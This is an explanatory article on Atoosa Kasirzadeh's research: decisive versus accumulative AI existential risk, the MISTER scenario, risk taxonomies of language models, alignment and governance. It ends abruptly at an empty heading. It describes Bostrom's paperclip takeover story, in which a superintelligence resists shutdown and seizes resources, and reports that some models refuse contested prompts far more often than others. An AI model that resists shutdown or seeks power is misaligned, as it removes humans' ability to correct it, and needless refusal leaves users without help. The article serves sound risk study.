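# Atoosa Kasirzadeh on decisive and accumulative AI existential risk and on aligning language models

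## Who is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and which debates does her work address?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher who joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. She is an assistant professor of philosophy there, with a courtesy appointment in the Software and Societal Systems Department. Her best-known paper concerns existential risk from artificial intelligence, the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. She argues that many smaller harms could build up to such an outcome, whereas most discussion of the risk assumes one abrupt event. With Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, she has also written about alignment, which means making an AI system act according to chosen human values, norms or intentions.

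In Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, Kasirzadeh named two lines of research, risk governance and value alignment. In risk governance, she studies how policies and organisations can identify, measure and reduce AI risks, drawing on fields with long experience of managing risk, such as aviation safety. She also asks when minor risks accumulate into a systemic one. In value alignment, she studies how people define and measure the values they want an AI system to respect.

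### Career and chronology

Kasirzadeh came to philosophy from engineering. After two degrees in systems engineering, she completed a doctorate in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique de Montréal in 2015, according to her former page at the Australian National University. Her field was operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating scarce resources, and she used Air Canada data to design personalised schedules for pilots and co-pilots. She told Carnegie Mellon University that she learned from this work how computational systems influence organisations, and that she grew curious about the values people build into them. She completed a second doctorate, in the philosophy of science and technology, at the University of Toronto in 2021.

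Around that time she was also a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University and a visiting research scientist at DeepMind, according to her former staff page at the University of Edinburgh. From January 2022 until June 2024 she was a Chancellor's Fellow at Edinburgh and research lead at its Centre for Technomoral Futures. Her Knight First Amendment Institute biography also lists a post as a group research lead at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

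Much of the work she is known for predates Carnegie Mellon. She and Gabriel were among the 23 people who wrote *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which catalogues the possible harms of the systems behind chatbots. She and Gabriel then wrote *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on the norms a chatbot should follow in conversation, while she was at Edinburgh. *Philosophy & Technology* published it in 2023. Gabriel's background is in political philosophy. According to the MINT Lab, he taught at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan before joining DeepMind.

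Kasirzadeh posted the first version of *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* on 15 January 2024, while she was at Edinburgh, and a second version three weeks later. She had moved to Carnegie Mellon by the time she posted a third in January 2025. *Philosophical Studies* published the final article on 30 March 2025.

Sources differ on Kasirzadeh's current employment. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports her through its AI2050 fellowship, describes her on its *Fellows Community* page as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. In May 2026 a trade site reported that she had joined DeepMind full-time. Her own PhilPeople profile lists both jobs but not how she divides her hours, so it does not confirm the full-time move. The website of GovAI, an AI governance research centre where she is an affiliate, mentions only the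 professorship. Her DeepMind job is relevant in either case because the company builds the kind of system whose governance she writes about.

### Existential risk, social risk, superintelligence and alignment

An *existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The second case includes futures in which people survive but can never rebuild what they have lost. A century of hardship followed by recovery would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. The definition applies whether the harm is sudden or gradual, and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on this.

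*Social risks* are AI harms such as manipulation, discrimination, surveillance or job loss; Kasirzadeh also calls them "ethical risks". Researchers usually treat them as serious but not existential. If a biased screening program keeps someone from getting a job, for example, it harms that person but doesn't threaten civilisation.

A *superintelligence* is an AI system more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the idea central to discussions of human extinction. The worry is that people could not correct or stop such a system, so a mistake in its goals might kill everyone.

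That worry is one reason for wanting *alignment*, though Kasirzadeh uses the word to cover much more than keeping control. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave consistently with human values, goals or instructions. She then points out that anyone who calls a system aligned has taken a moral stand on which actions are good and whose values are good. Engineers can raise a model's score for accuracy or relevance, but somebody has to decide whether the score measures the right thing for the people who will use the model. She calls her approach "socio-technical" for this reason.

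Her example is CIVICS, a multilingual collection of prompts on contested subjects such as immigration, disability rights and LGBTQ+ rights, which she built with researchers from Hugging Face and the University of Amsterdam. The team tested the prompts on language models from different parts of the world. Qwen, a Chinese model, refused to answer four times as often as Mistral, a French one. The models differed on whether countries should grant immigrants asylum, and a model might accept a statement in English but reject it in Turkish. Kasirzadeh attributes the refusals partly to the developers' values and decisions, and suggests the differing answers could reflect biases in the training data.

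Results of this kind are good evidence that models are not neutral on such subjects, but they do not show which of the conflicting answers is the aligned one. Kasirzadeh accepts this, and says that even a good technical method for giving an AI system human preferences would not settle whose preferences to choose.

### The split between two research communities

By 2023, many people who studied the dangers of AI had split into two camps, one concerned with extinction and the other with harms already under way. The split became very public in the first week of May that year. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks shaped many of today's AI systems, had just left Google after a decade there to speak openly about his fears. He told CNN, Jennifer Korn reported, that AI systems were "getting smarter than us" and that people should worry seriously about how to keep control of them.

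CNN also asked him about Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out in 2020. She had studied the harms of large language models before companies sold them widely. In her existential-risk paper, Kasirzadeh quotes his reply that Gebru's concerns were different from his and less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

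Hinton made the same distinction when he spoke to PBS on 5 May. He listed fake news, political polarisation, unemployment and the danger that only the rich would gain from higher productivity. He said other people were already talking about those problems, and about bias and discrimination. He did not deny the harms that Gebru studied, but he wanted to talk about superintelligent AI taking control.

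Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his ten years of influence at the company, especially after Gebru's removal, according to Fortune (2023). Some critics also feared that talk of superhuman machines, which did not yet exist, was drawing effort away from safeguards on products already on sale and largely unregulated. This concern had practical weight because that same week the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI's near-term and long-term risks, and European lawmakers were speeding up negotiations on new AI rules.

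People can disagree separately about whether superintelligence is likely to escape human control, how much weight to give a small chance of extinction against certain harm to people now alive, and whether warnings about extinction crowd out regulation. Someone could accept Hinton's forecast in full and still share Mitchell's complaint. But Hinton's ranking of the concerns and most of the complaint about distraction both rest on the assumption that present harms and a future existential catastrophe are separate subjects. Kasirzadeh tries to remove that assumption with her accumulative hypothesis, according to which present harms can themselves build up to an existential catastrophe. She presents it as a way to reconcile views that look incompatible.

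She is well placed to try, having worked on both sides. Kasirzadeh notes on her website that she was programme co-chair of the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue for research on present harms. She held the same role at the 2025 and 2026 conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Her papers from the Edinburgh years include one on algorithmic fairness and structural injustice, a subject much closer to Gebru's than to Hinton's.

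### The taxonomy of language-model risks

The 2021 catalogue that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel helped write is an early link between her two lines of work. Laura Weidinger of DeepMind led the project, which ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues posted the long version on 8 December 2021. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), followed at the FAccT conference in June 2022.

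The team used "language model" to mean a program that learns from a large body of text how probable different sequences of words are, and generates new text by sampling from those probabilities. The researchers first held workshops within DeepMind, where people from different disciplines tried to foresee what might go wrong with such models. They then searched the technical, philosophical and social-science literature for problems they had missed. They identified 21 risks in six areas, which appear below under their 2022 names.

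| Risk area | How the harm arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes; insults; worse performance for some languages and social groups |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or correctly infers private or dangerous information | Leaks of personal data |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false or poor-quality statements | Bad medical or legal advice; loss of trust in shared information |
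| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to do harm | Disinformation campaigns; personalised fraud; code for cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the model and misjudge what it is | Overreliance on a system that seems human; manipulation of users |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Companies run the models at scale, and gains and costs fall unevenly | Energy use; worse jobs; damage to creative work |

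Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" if someone had already seen it in a language model, and "anticipated" if no one had but they judged it likely enough to deserve attention. Stereotyping was an observed risk. In one set of tests they cite, OpenAI's GPT-3 completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. The labels don't estimate how probable or severe a harm is, so the taxonomy is better read as a list of risks than as a ranking.

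Its practical use comes from the middle column. If a model leaks private data because that data was in its training text, developers can start by removing it. Weidinger and colleagues warn, however, that a remedy for one risk can make another worse. For instance, tools that filter out abusive language wrongly flag a disproportionate share of what marginalised groups write, so a developer who relies on them to reduce hate speech may increase discrimination. For this reason, the team wanted people to consider the whole list together. Kasirzadeh later makes interactions among harms central to her account of existential risk, in which the harms also worsen one another directly.

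One entry concerns a longer-term risk, which Weidinger and colleagues call value lock-in. A model trained on text from a particular period may entrench that period's categories even as society changes. They give the example of the word "queer", a slur that the people it targeted reclaimed. A model with an older vocabulary could hinder a similar change. Writers on existential risk use the same phrase for a danger on a far larger scale, a future whose values humanity can no longer revise.

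The taxonomy also led towards the work on alignment. Its fifth area concerns conversational agents, which are systems that talk directly with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote a paper about these systems the following year. In it, they cite the 2022 version of the taxonomy among efforts to identify and reduce particular harms. They consider that approach useful but insufficient, because a chatbot with none of the known faults might still not be a good partner in conversation.

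The taxonomy deliberately barely covers existential risk. In the 2021 version, Weidinger and colleagues excluded harms that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. This kept the two subjects as far apart as Hinton would in 2023. In the 2022 version, they again referred readers elsewhere for superintelligence, but added, without explaining how, that many of the risks on their list "intersect with longer-term concerns". Kasirzadeh offered an explanation in January 2024, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption are among the causes of collapse.

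## How could many smaller AI harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh explains how accumulating AI harms could wear down a society's ability to recover from shocks, until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. She uses "risk" to mean a route by which AI could cause a catastrophe, and she doesn't estimate the probability or expected harm of the routes she describes.

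### The decisive hypothesis

Kasirzadeh takes the usual picture of one abrupt catastrophe partly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about existential risk. Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events that are disastrous only when added together. He describes a true existential catastrophe as the moment in history when humanity failed.

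Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that end in extinction or unrecoverable decline. She writes mostly about superintelligence but says the same description fits narrower systems with extreme and uncontrollable abilities. She also acknowledges that a growing number of researchers see the risk differently.

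The usual argument for decisive AI existential risk rests on two theses that Bostrom set out. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any project.

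Bostrom's paperclip example combines the two. Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to get rid of people. It also needs material, and human bodies contain some. The machine ends up killing everyone, although it never hated anyone. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute a similar story to Marvin Minsky, in which a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

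The orthogonality thesis explains why great intelligence would not correct a silly goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis explains why a harmless goal could still bring a machine into conflict with people. Neither shows that the machine would win. Bostrom stated this further assumption in 2002, when he described a superintelligence annihilating humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Someone who doubts that assumption can accept both theses and still doubt that the machine would destroy humankind.

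### The accumulative hypothesis

Researchers usually separate social risks from existential ones by how widely the harm extends and whether society can recover. Kasirzadeh finds this distinction useful in practice, but thinks few people have studied how social harms could grow into existential ones. Under her accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI results from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which gradually weaken the whole system's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

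*Resilience* is a system's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. The smaller harms weaken civilisation's resilience rather than destroying civilisation directly, so even a fairly modest later shock could be catastrophic. Kasirzadeh allows for that shock to come from events unrelated to AI.

The final catastrophe may therefore be as sudden as the one in the paperclip story. Although a follower of Ord could call the trigger the decisive event, it would explain very little, because a healthy society would have withstood it. Preventing that one shock would leave a weakened society just as exposed to the next. Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a graph on which the danger rises along a jagged line, with dips for partial recoveries. The time axis has no units because she isn't predicting when anything will happen.

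Kasirzadeh claims only that "critically significant" social harms have this effect. She doesn't set the threshold, but suggests that people could do so using risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and continual monitoring. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether a society has moved closer to collapse.

She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can alter the climate irreversibly. Ord also describes climate change as gradual, in contrast to the sudden danger of nuclear war, though he was not discussing AI. The comparison is less helpful for measuring the harms, because greenhouse gases collect in one atmosphere, where scientists can measure their concentration, whereas identity theft, unemployment and distrust have no common unit.

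### How disturbances spread through a system

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how the harms could combine. Systems analysis is the study of how disturbances spread, amplify and cause sudden change in a set of interconnected parts. Ludwig von Bertalanffy pioneered the approach, and Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows developed it. An analyst has to decide what the parts are, how they influence one another and where the system ends.

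The process has four stages, which a stock market can illustrate. The first is an initial perturbation, such as a trading program making a small mistake and selling too cheaply. The effect propagates through the network when other programs respond to the lower price. It then amplifies, because their sales push the price down further and prompt more sales. If the price falls far enough, the market crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, with buyers disappearing and trading stopping. Kasirzadeh compares this last stage to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

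Kasirzadeh describes two ways AI could amplify a disturbance. In an error cascade, one system takes another's mistake as input and builds on it. In a feedback loop, the effect returns to where it began and makes the original disturbance larger.

One of her sources on cascades, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), presents a mathematical model of paired networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer, and each computer depends on one station. When some stations fail, their computers lose power. The computer network then breaks into fragments, and any computer outside the main fragment also stops working, which disables the station that relied on it. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until they stop spreading or almost nothing works.

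Suppose both networks are random and each node (a station or a computer) has on average *a* links within its own network. The pair survives only if the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure is greater than 2.4554/*a*. With an average of four links per node, this threshold is about 61%, so losing about 39% of the nodes brings down both networks. A single network of the same kind would hold together until it had lost 75%. The collapse is also abrupt. Just above the threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work after the cascade, and just below it practically none do. Highly connected hubs make a single network robust against random failures, but they protect a coupled pair much less because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

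This is good evidence that dependence between systems can turn a moderate loss into a total one, but it does not apply directly to the collapse of a society. Nodes in the model fail because they lose something they depend on, and none carries extra load, although Kasirzadeh describes the result as one in which failures overload other components. Buldyrev and colleagues also leave out repairs, such as engineers restarting a power station, so a failed node never recovers.

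Kasirzadeh applies systems analysis to the world as a whole, concentrating on its economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI could replace routine office work and change how financial markets operate, and the gains would go mostly to people who already have the means to adapt. In politics, she describes a loop in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which eventually weakens democratic institutions. Military uses of AI affect which technologies states develop and the balance of power between those states. Each subsystem influences the others. For example, political decisions about funding and regulation steer AI research, and national security strategy depends on the economy. She doesn't estimate how strong these links are.

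### The two pathways compared

Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative pathways on three points.

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Pattern of spread | Rapid, through nearly every subsystem, because the superintelligence has access to all of them | Selective, along the links between particular clusters of subsystems |
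| Course of the catastrophe | Immediate acceleration in one direction, with nothing to check it | Interacting disruptions gradually reduce resilience until a trigger causes collapse |

Feedback loops work differently on the two pathways. On the decisive pathway, the paperclip machine acquires computers, which make it more capable, so it can acquire more. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. On the accumulative pathway, regulators, courts and central banks can correct local failures at first, but they become less able to do so as the damage reaches them too.

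The two hypotheses therefore depend on different large assumptions. The decisive hypothesis assumes that a machine could overcome human resistance almost everywhere. The accumulative hypothesis needs no such machine, but it assumes that people would fail to repair the damage for what may be many years, even though they could see at least some of it. Tests of what AI systems can do are mainly relevant to the decisive hypothesis, while the history of how societies have coped with unemployment, propaganda and failing infrastructure is mainly relevant to the accumulative one.

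### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh uses a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", to show how the accumulative pathway might unfold. A perfect storm is a rare combination of circumstances that people could have managed separately. MISTER stands for the social risks that combine in the scenario: **M**anipulation, **I**nsecurity threats, **S**urveillance and erosion of **T**rust, **E**conomic destabilisation, and **R**ights infringement. The scenario's figures are assumptions she makes to describe the setting, not forecasts.

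In this world people rely on AI assistants for decisions and companionship, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. AI assistants adapt their manipulation to how each person responds. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people struggle to tell whether a message that appears to come from someone they know is genuine. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

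Mass surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and citizens censor themselves because someone might be watching. The surveillance also infringes their rights to privacy and free expression, and AI profiling exposes some of them to discrimination.

In the scenario's economy, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The promised new jobs have not appeared on a large scale, because AI systems handle their own maintenance and improvement. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China, with separate technologies and competing digital currencies. AI trading systems make the markets more volatile.

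Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without power and disrupting essential services. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and the economic losses lead to protests and riots. Order is hard to restore because years of disinformation have divided people and destroyed trust. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the new conditions and spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate an international response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh describes recovery at this point as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility.

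The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, is an odd choice for her purpose. Elsewhere she says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but this attack would be a disaster even for a healthy one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes failures that share a cause from failures that spread from one system to another. The blackouts share a cause, the coordinated attack, and the cascade begins only when they lead to the market collapse and riots.

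The background harms also contribute unequally. Unstable markets and distrust clearly make the blackouts worse. But the engineered pathogens play no part once the crisis begins, and Kasirzadeh lists rights infringements among the converging crises without showing which step they cause or worsen. The scenario coherently describes how several social harms could interact, but a story cannot establish how strong those interactions would be.

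### A numerical illustration

The numbers that follow are this reference's own illustration, and they measure nothing in the real world. Let *R*, a society's resilience, be the size of the largest shock from which it can ever recover. It starts at 100. Each harm lowers *R* by 10 points on its own, and each pair of harms lowers it by a further 2 points because they make each other worse. Distrust, for instance, makes it harder to organise a response to a cyberattack. With *n* harms there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

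*R* = 100 − 10*n* − *n*(*n* − 1).

The shock is a large blackout, and its size is always 40.

| Number of harms | Resilience if the harms don't interact | Resilience if they do | Result of the blackout if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Recovery |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | Recovery |
| 2 | 80 | 78 | Recovery |
| 3 | 70 | 64 | Recovery |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | Recovery |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | Permanent collapse |

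The society at the top of the table easily survives a blackout that the one at the bottom does not. Without interactions, the five harms would have left resilience at 50, which is still enough to survive. Because the harms interact, someone who studies one by itself will underestimate it. A harm that lowers resilience by 10 points on its own lowers it by 18, from 48 to 30, when it arrives fifth. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that analysts can add up expected losses even when the harms are connected, but they must estimate each loss with the other harms present and count nothing twice.

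If the society repairs some of the damage and regains 15 points before the blackout, its resilience is 45 and it recovers instead. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes no comparable repair. Jedlička (2026) observes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback in the scenario only reinforces the risks.

The example also assumes its most important step, that the collapse in the last row is permanent, because *R* is defined as the limit beyond which a society never recovers. The arithmetic gives no reason to think that AI harms could push a real society past such a limit. If *R* were instead the largest shock from which a society could recover within a century, every number in the table could stay the same, and the last row might describe a terrible period followed by rebuilding.

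Sienicki and Sienicki say that reaching a permanent endpoint "requires a further causal argument", and that failure to recover within a limited period does not establish permanence. Anyone making that argument for the MISTER scenario would have to explain why the survivors of the blackouts, riots and wars could never rebuild anywhere in the world.

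## Does the accumulative argument hold, and what would it change in AI governance?

In her paper, Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis, about whether humanity would recover and whether anyone could use such a complex model. Later authors have raised harder objections about the abrupt ending and how people would react before it.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that a collapse of civilisation is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity has survived every previous one. She replies that no past civilisation was as interconnected as today's world. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life worldwide, and she thinks a collapse in one sector or region could spread in the same way.

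This explains how a collapse could become global, and gives some reason to expect a slower recovery, because there might be no unaffected society left to help the survivors. But a global disaster can still be temporary. COVID-19, for example, reached nearly every country without ending civilisation in any of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in different circumstances, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. They add that humanity could recover without restoring today's institutions or technologies, as long as it regains the capacity for a viable future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite earlier work for the view that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable. That judgement concerns collapse in general, so something specific to AI could still make recovery harder, though Kasirzadeh doesn't say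 what.

In her discussion of governance, Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her idea that she could fall back on, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", under which the damage need not be permanent. Almost all of her account of how harms interact would still hold under this version, as would most of her case for monitoring them.

### Can anyone use so complex a model?

It may be impossible to track many small disruptions over decades and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. The paperclip story is simple and elegant, but it ignores most of what happens when AI systems interact with economies and governments. With a more realistic model, people would know what to monitor, such as compounding effects and early signs of instability. She also calls for simulations using system dynamics, a method that represents changing quantities and the feedback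 between them.

A model can be realistic and still be useless for prediction, so her reply depends on someone doing this work. She acknowledges that researchers would still have to check their models against historical data and controlled experiments, and that they don't yet know which warning signs would show that a society was near a threshold.

Some later work maps causal pathways, which is a step towards simulation. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but deliberately leaves out quantitative modelling. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a similar method, in which analysts trace the steps from an AI capability through intermediate states to damage in society. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting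 AI* (2025), research on the risks that emerge when AI systems interact is only beginning.

An analyst can use a flowchart to decide which links to investigate. But it doesn't include rates, so it can't show whether a society would repair damage faster than new damage arrived. A simulation might show this, but whether it would support the accumulative hypothesis is still unknown.

### Is it really different from a decisive catastrophe?

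The two types are less distinct than their names suggest, because the accumulative pathway can also end abruptly. Grey and Segerie borrow Kasirzadeh's terms but describe a decisive failure as one in which a clear trigger pushes connected systems past a threshold, "though the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand". By that definition, her accumulative scenario would be decisive. Grey and Segerie's small-scale example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in minutes.

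Grey and Segerie classify a catastrophe by how it unfolds at the end, whereas Kasirzadeh classifies it by what made it possible. Her distinction holds up in clear cases, because a healthy society would survive a regional blackout but perhaps not a hostile superintelligence. But some cases fall in between. If a superintelligence seized power only because years of disinformation had left governments unable to cooperate, the decisive and accumulative hypotheses would each describe part of the cause.

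Nuclear weapons are also hard to classify as either a decisive or an accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to nuclear proliferation, in which each new weapon slightly increases the danger. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as her example of a decisive risk. Both uses are reasonable, since states build up arsenals over decades and could use them in a day.

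Vredenburgh also defines decisive risk more narrowly than Kasirzadeh does. She says that decisive risks come from agents who have centralised control over the means of destruction and who act alone or intentionally together. Kasirzadeh requires only an abrupt, large-scale event. If automated weapons on several sides set one another off by accident and killed everyone, the event could count as decisive under Kasirzadeh's definition but not under Vredenburgh's.

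### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that a society would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. He objects that the feedback in the MISTER scenario is purely reinforcing and that nobody in it organises effectively to stop the process. He blames the choice of method, because he considers systems analysis poor at representing conflict and human agency.

His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in 1830–1834. He sees early signs of the same reaction to AI in strikes by creative workers, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. For example, the European Union's social security and employment protections might absorb job losses better than American institutions, and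 the Chinese state could control deployment more tightly.

Beliefs about AI could also change how it develops. A bank with sound finances can fail because its customers expect it to. A prediction of AI catastrophe might have the opposite effect and frighten people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before any such AI exists.

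He is largely right about the scenario but too hard on the rest of the paper, where Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, some self-correction at first, and citizens who resist surveillance without success. In a footnote she also asks when corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But she gives no general reason why damage should keep exceeding repair.

Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance would succeed, either. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that societies which corrected themselves in the past may have been lucky. Large-scale conflict over AI could also weaken a society further. His objection is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, because it makes an unopposed decline look unlikely, but a society could still collapse even if people resisted.

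### Kasirzadeh's proposals for governance

Kasirzadeh thinks current AI governance has a "risk fragmentation problem". Policymakers, companies and researchers use separate frameworks, with different terms and methods, for social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks. People who assess immediate harms seldom connect them with long-term effects on society, so a danger could build up without anyone being responsible for noticing it.

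Kasirzadeh proposes combining two kinds of oversight. Central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would address decisive risks through international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency responses. A network of bodies would address accumulative risks, with each body monitoring one sector and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Existing institutions could do part of this work. She also wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social risks compound as to how a superintelligence might fail.

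This kind of monitoring would be worth having even if permanent collapse were impossible, since a temporary collapse would be terrible too. The difficulty is deciding who acts on the results. Unemployment, cyberattacks and public distrust could each stay within the limits set by the body responsible, yet be dangerous in combination. Kasirzadeh wants mechanisms to detect this, but she doesn't say who would have the authority to intervene, or in which sector.

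### Financial crises, stress tests and precaution

Vredenburgh develops the comparison with finance in a reply to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could save it. Their answers include a technical plateau, where AI never gains the abilities it would need to destroy humanity, and a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the dangerous systems. Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would not remove accumulative risk, which she calls "aggregative", because widespread use of AI systems at or below that plateau could still make institutions fragile.

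Kasirzadeh takes financial crises as the model case because no single bank causes one by manipulating the world economy. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system became more fragile, but no failures occurred that would have led to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock that the banks would earlier have survived could cause many of them to fail.

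This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a serious accident will persuade governments to ban dangerous AI, as accidents at nuclear power stations turned opinion against nuclear energy. Under accumulative risk, society may survive each accident but grow weaker, until it cannot absorb the next one. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing resilience directly. In a stress test, a central bank estimates whether banks would still have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. Similar tests for other institutions could partly answer the objection about complexity, because a regulator can find out how a hospital would cope with losing its AI systems without predicting when they will fail. Vredenburgh says researchers still have to develop such methods for AI.

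Another approach is to use the precautionary principle, roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that what the principle rules out depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI deployment carries an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe and that the principle rules out anything above 1%. Each deployment is well below that limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 deployments is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the principle rules out the series as a whole.

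The principle does not specify which of these calculations to use. Vredenburgh notes that decisive risk can have the same structure, if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the probability of extinction. She doubts that politicians will choose the wider scope, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change. She also does not think that regulators can simply allow weak safeguards and wait for an accident to change public opinion. Anyone who did this deliberately would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others, and the accident would have to be bad enough to prompt a ban without being an existential catastrophe.

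### Which risks do AI safety researchers study?

Fragmentation also depends on what people think AI safety is. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the common assumption that the field is mainly about existential risk. They worry that this assumption excludes researchers who approach safety in other ways, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the existential predictions against safety measures in general.

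They searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and their variants. They completed the search on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, which involved following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

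Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers faulty or unusual data that makes a model perform badly. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe.

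The review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed safety research concerns ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the method favours that result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so the search terms were bound to find many papers on noise. The two reviewers did keep only papers that gave safe AI as a motivation. But they left out most preprints and all discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about existential risk takes place, and they acknowledge both gaps. The classification also does not show whether the eight types of risk make one another worse.

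### Precursors and "Gradual Disempowerment"

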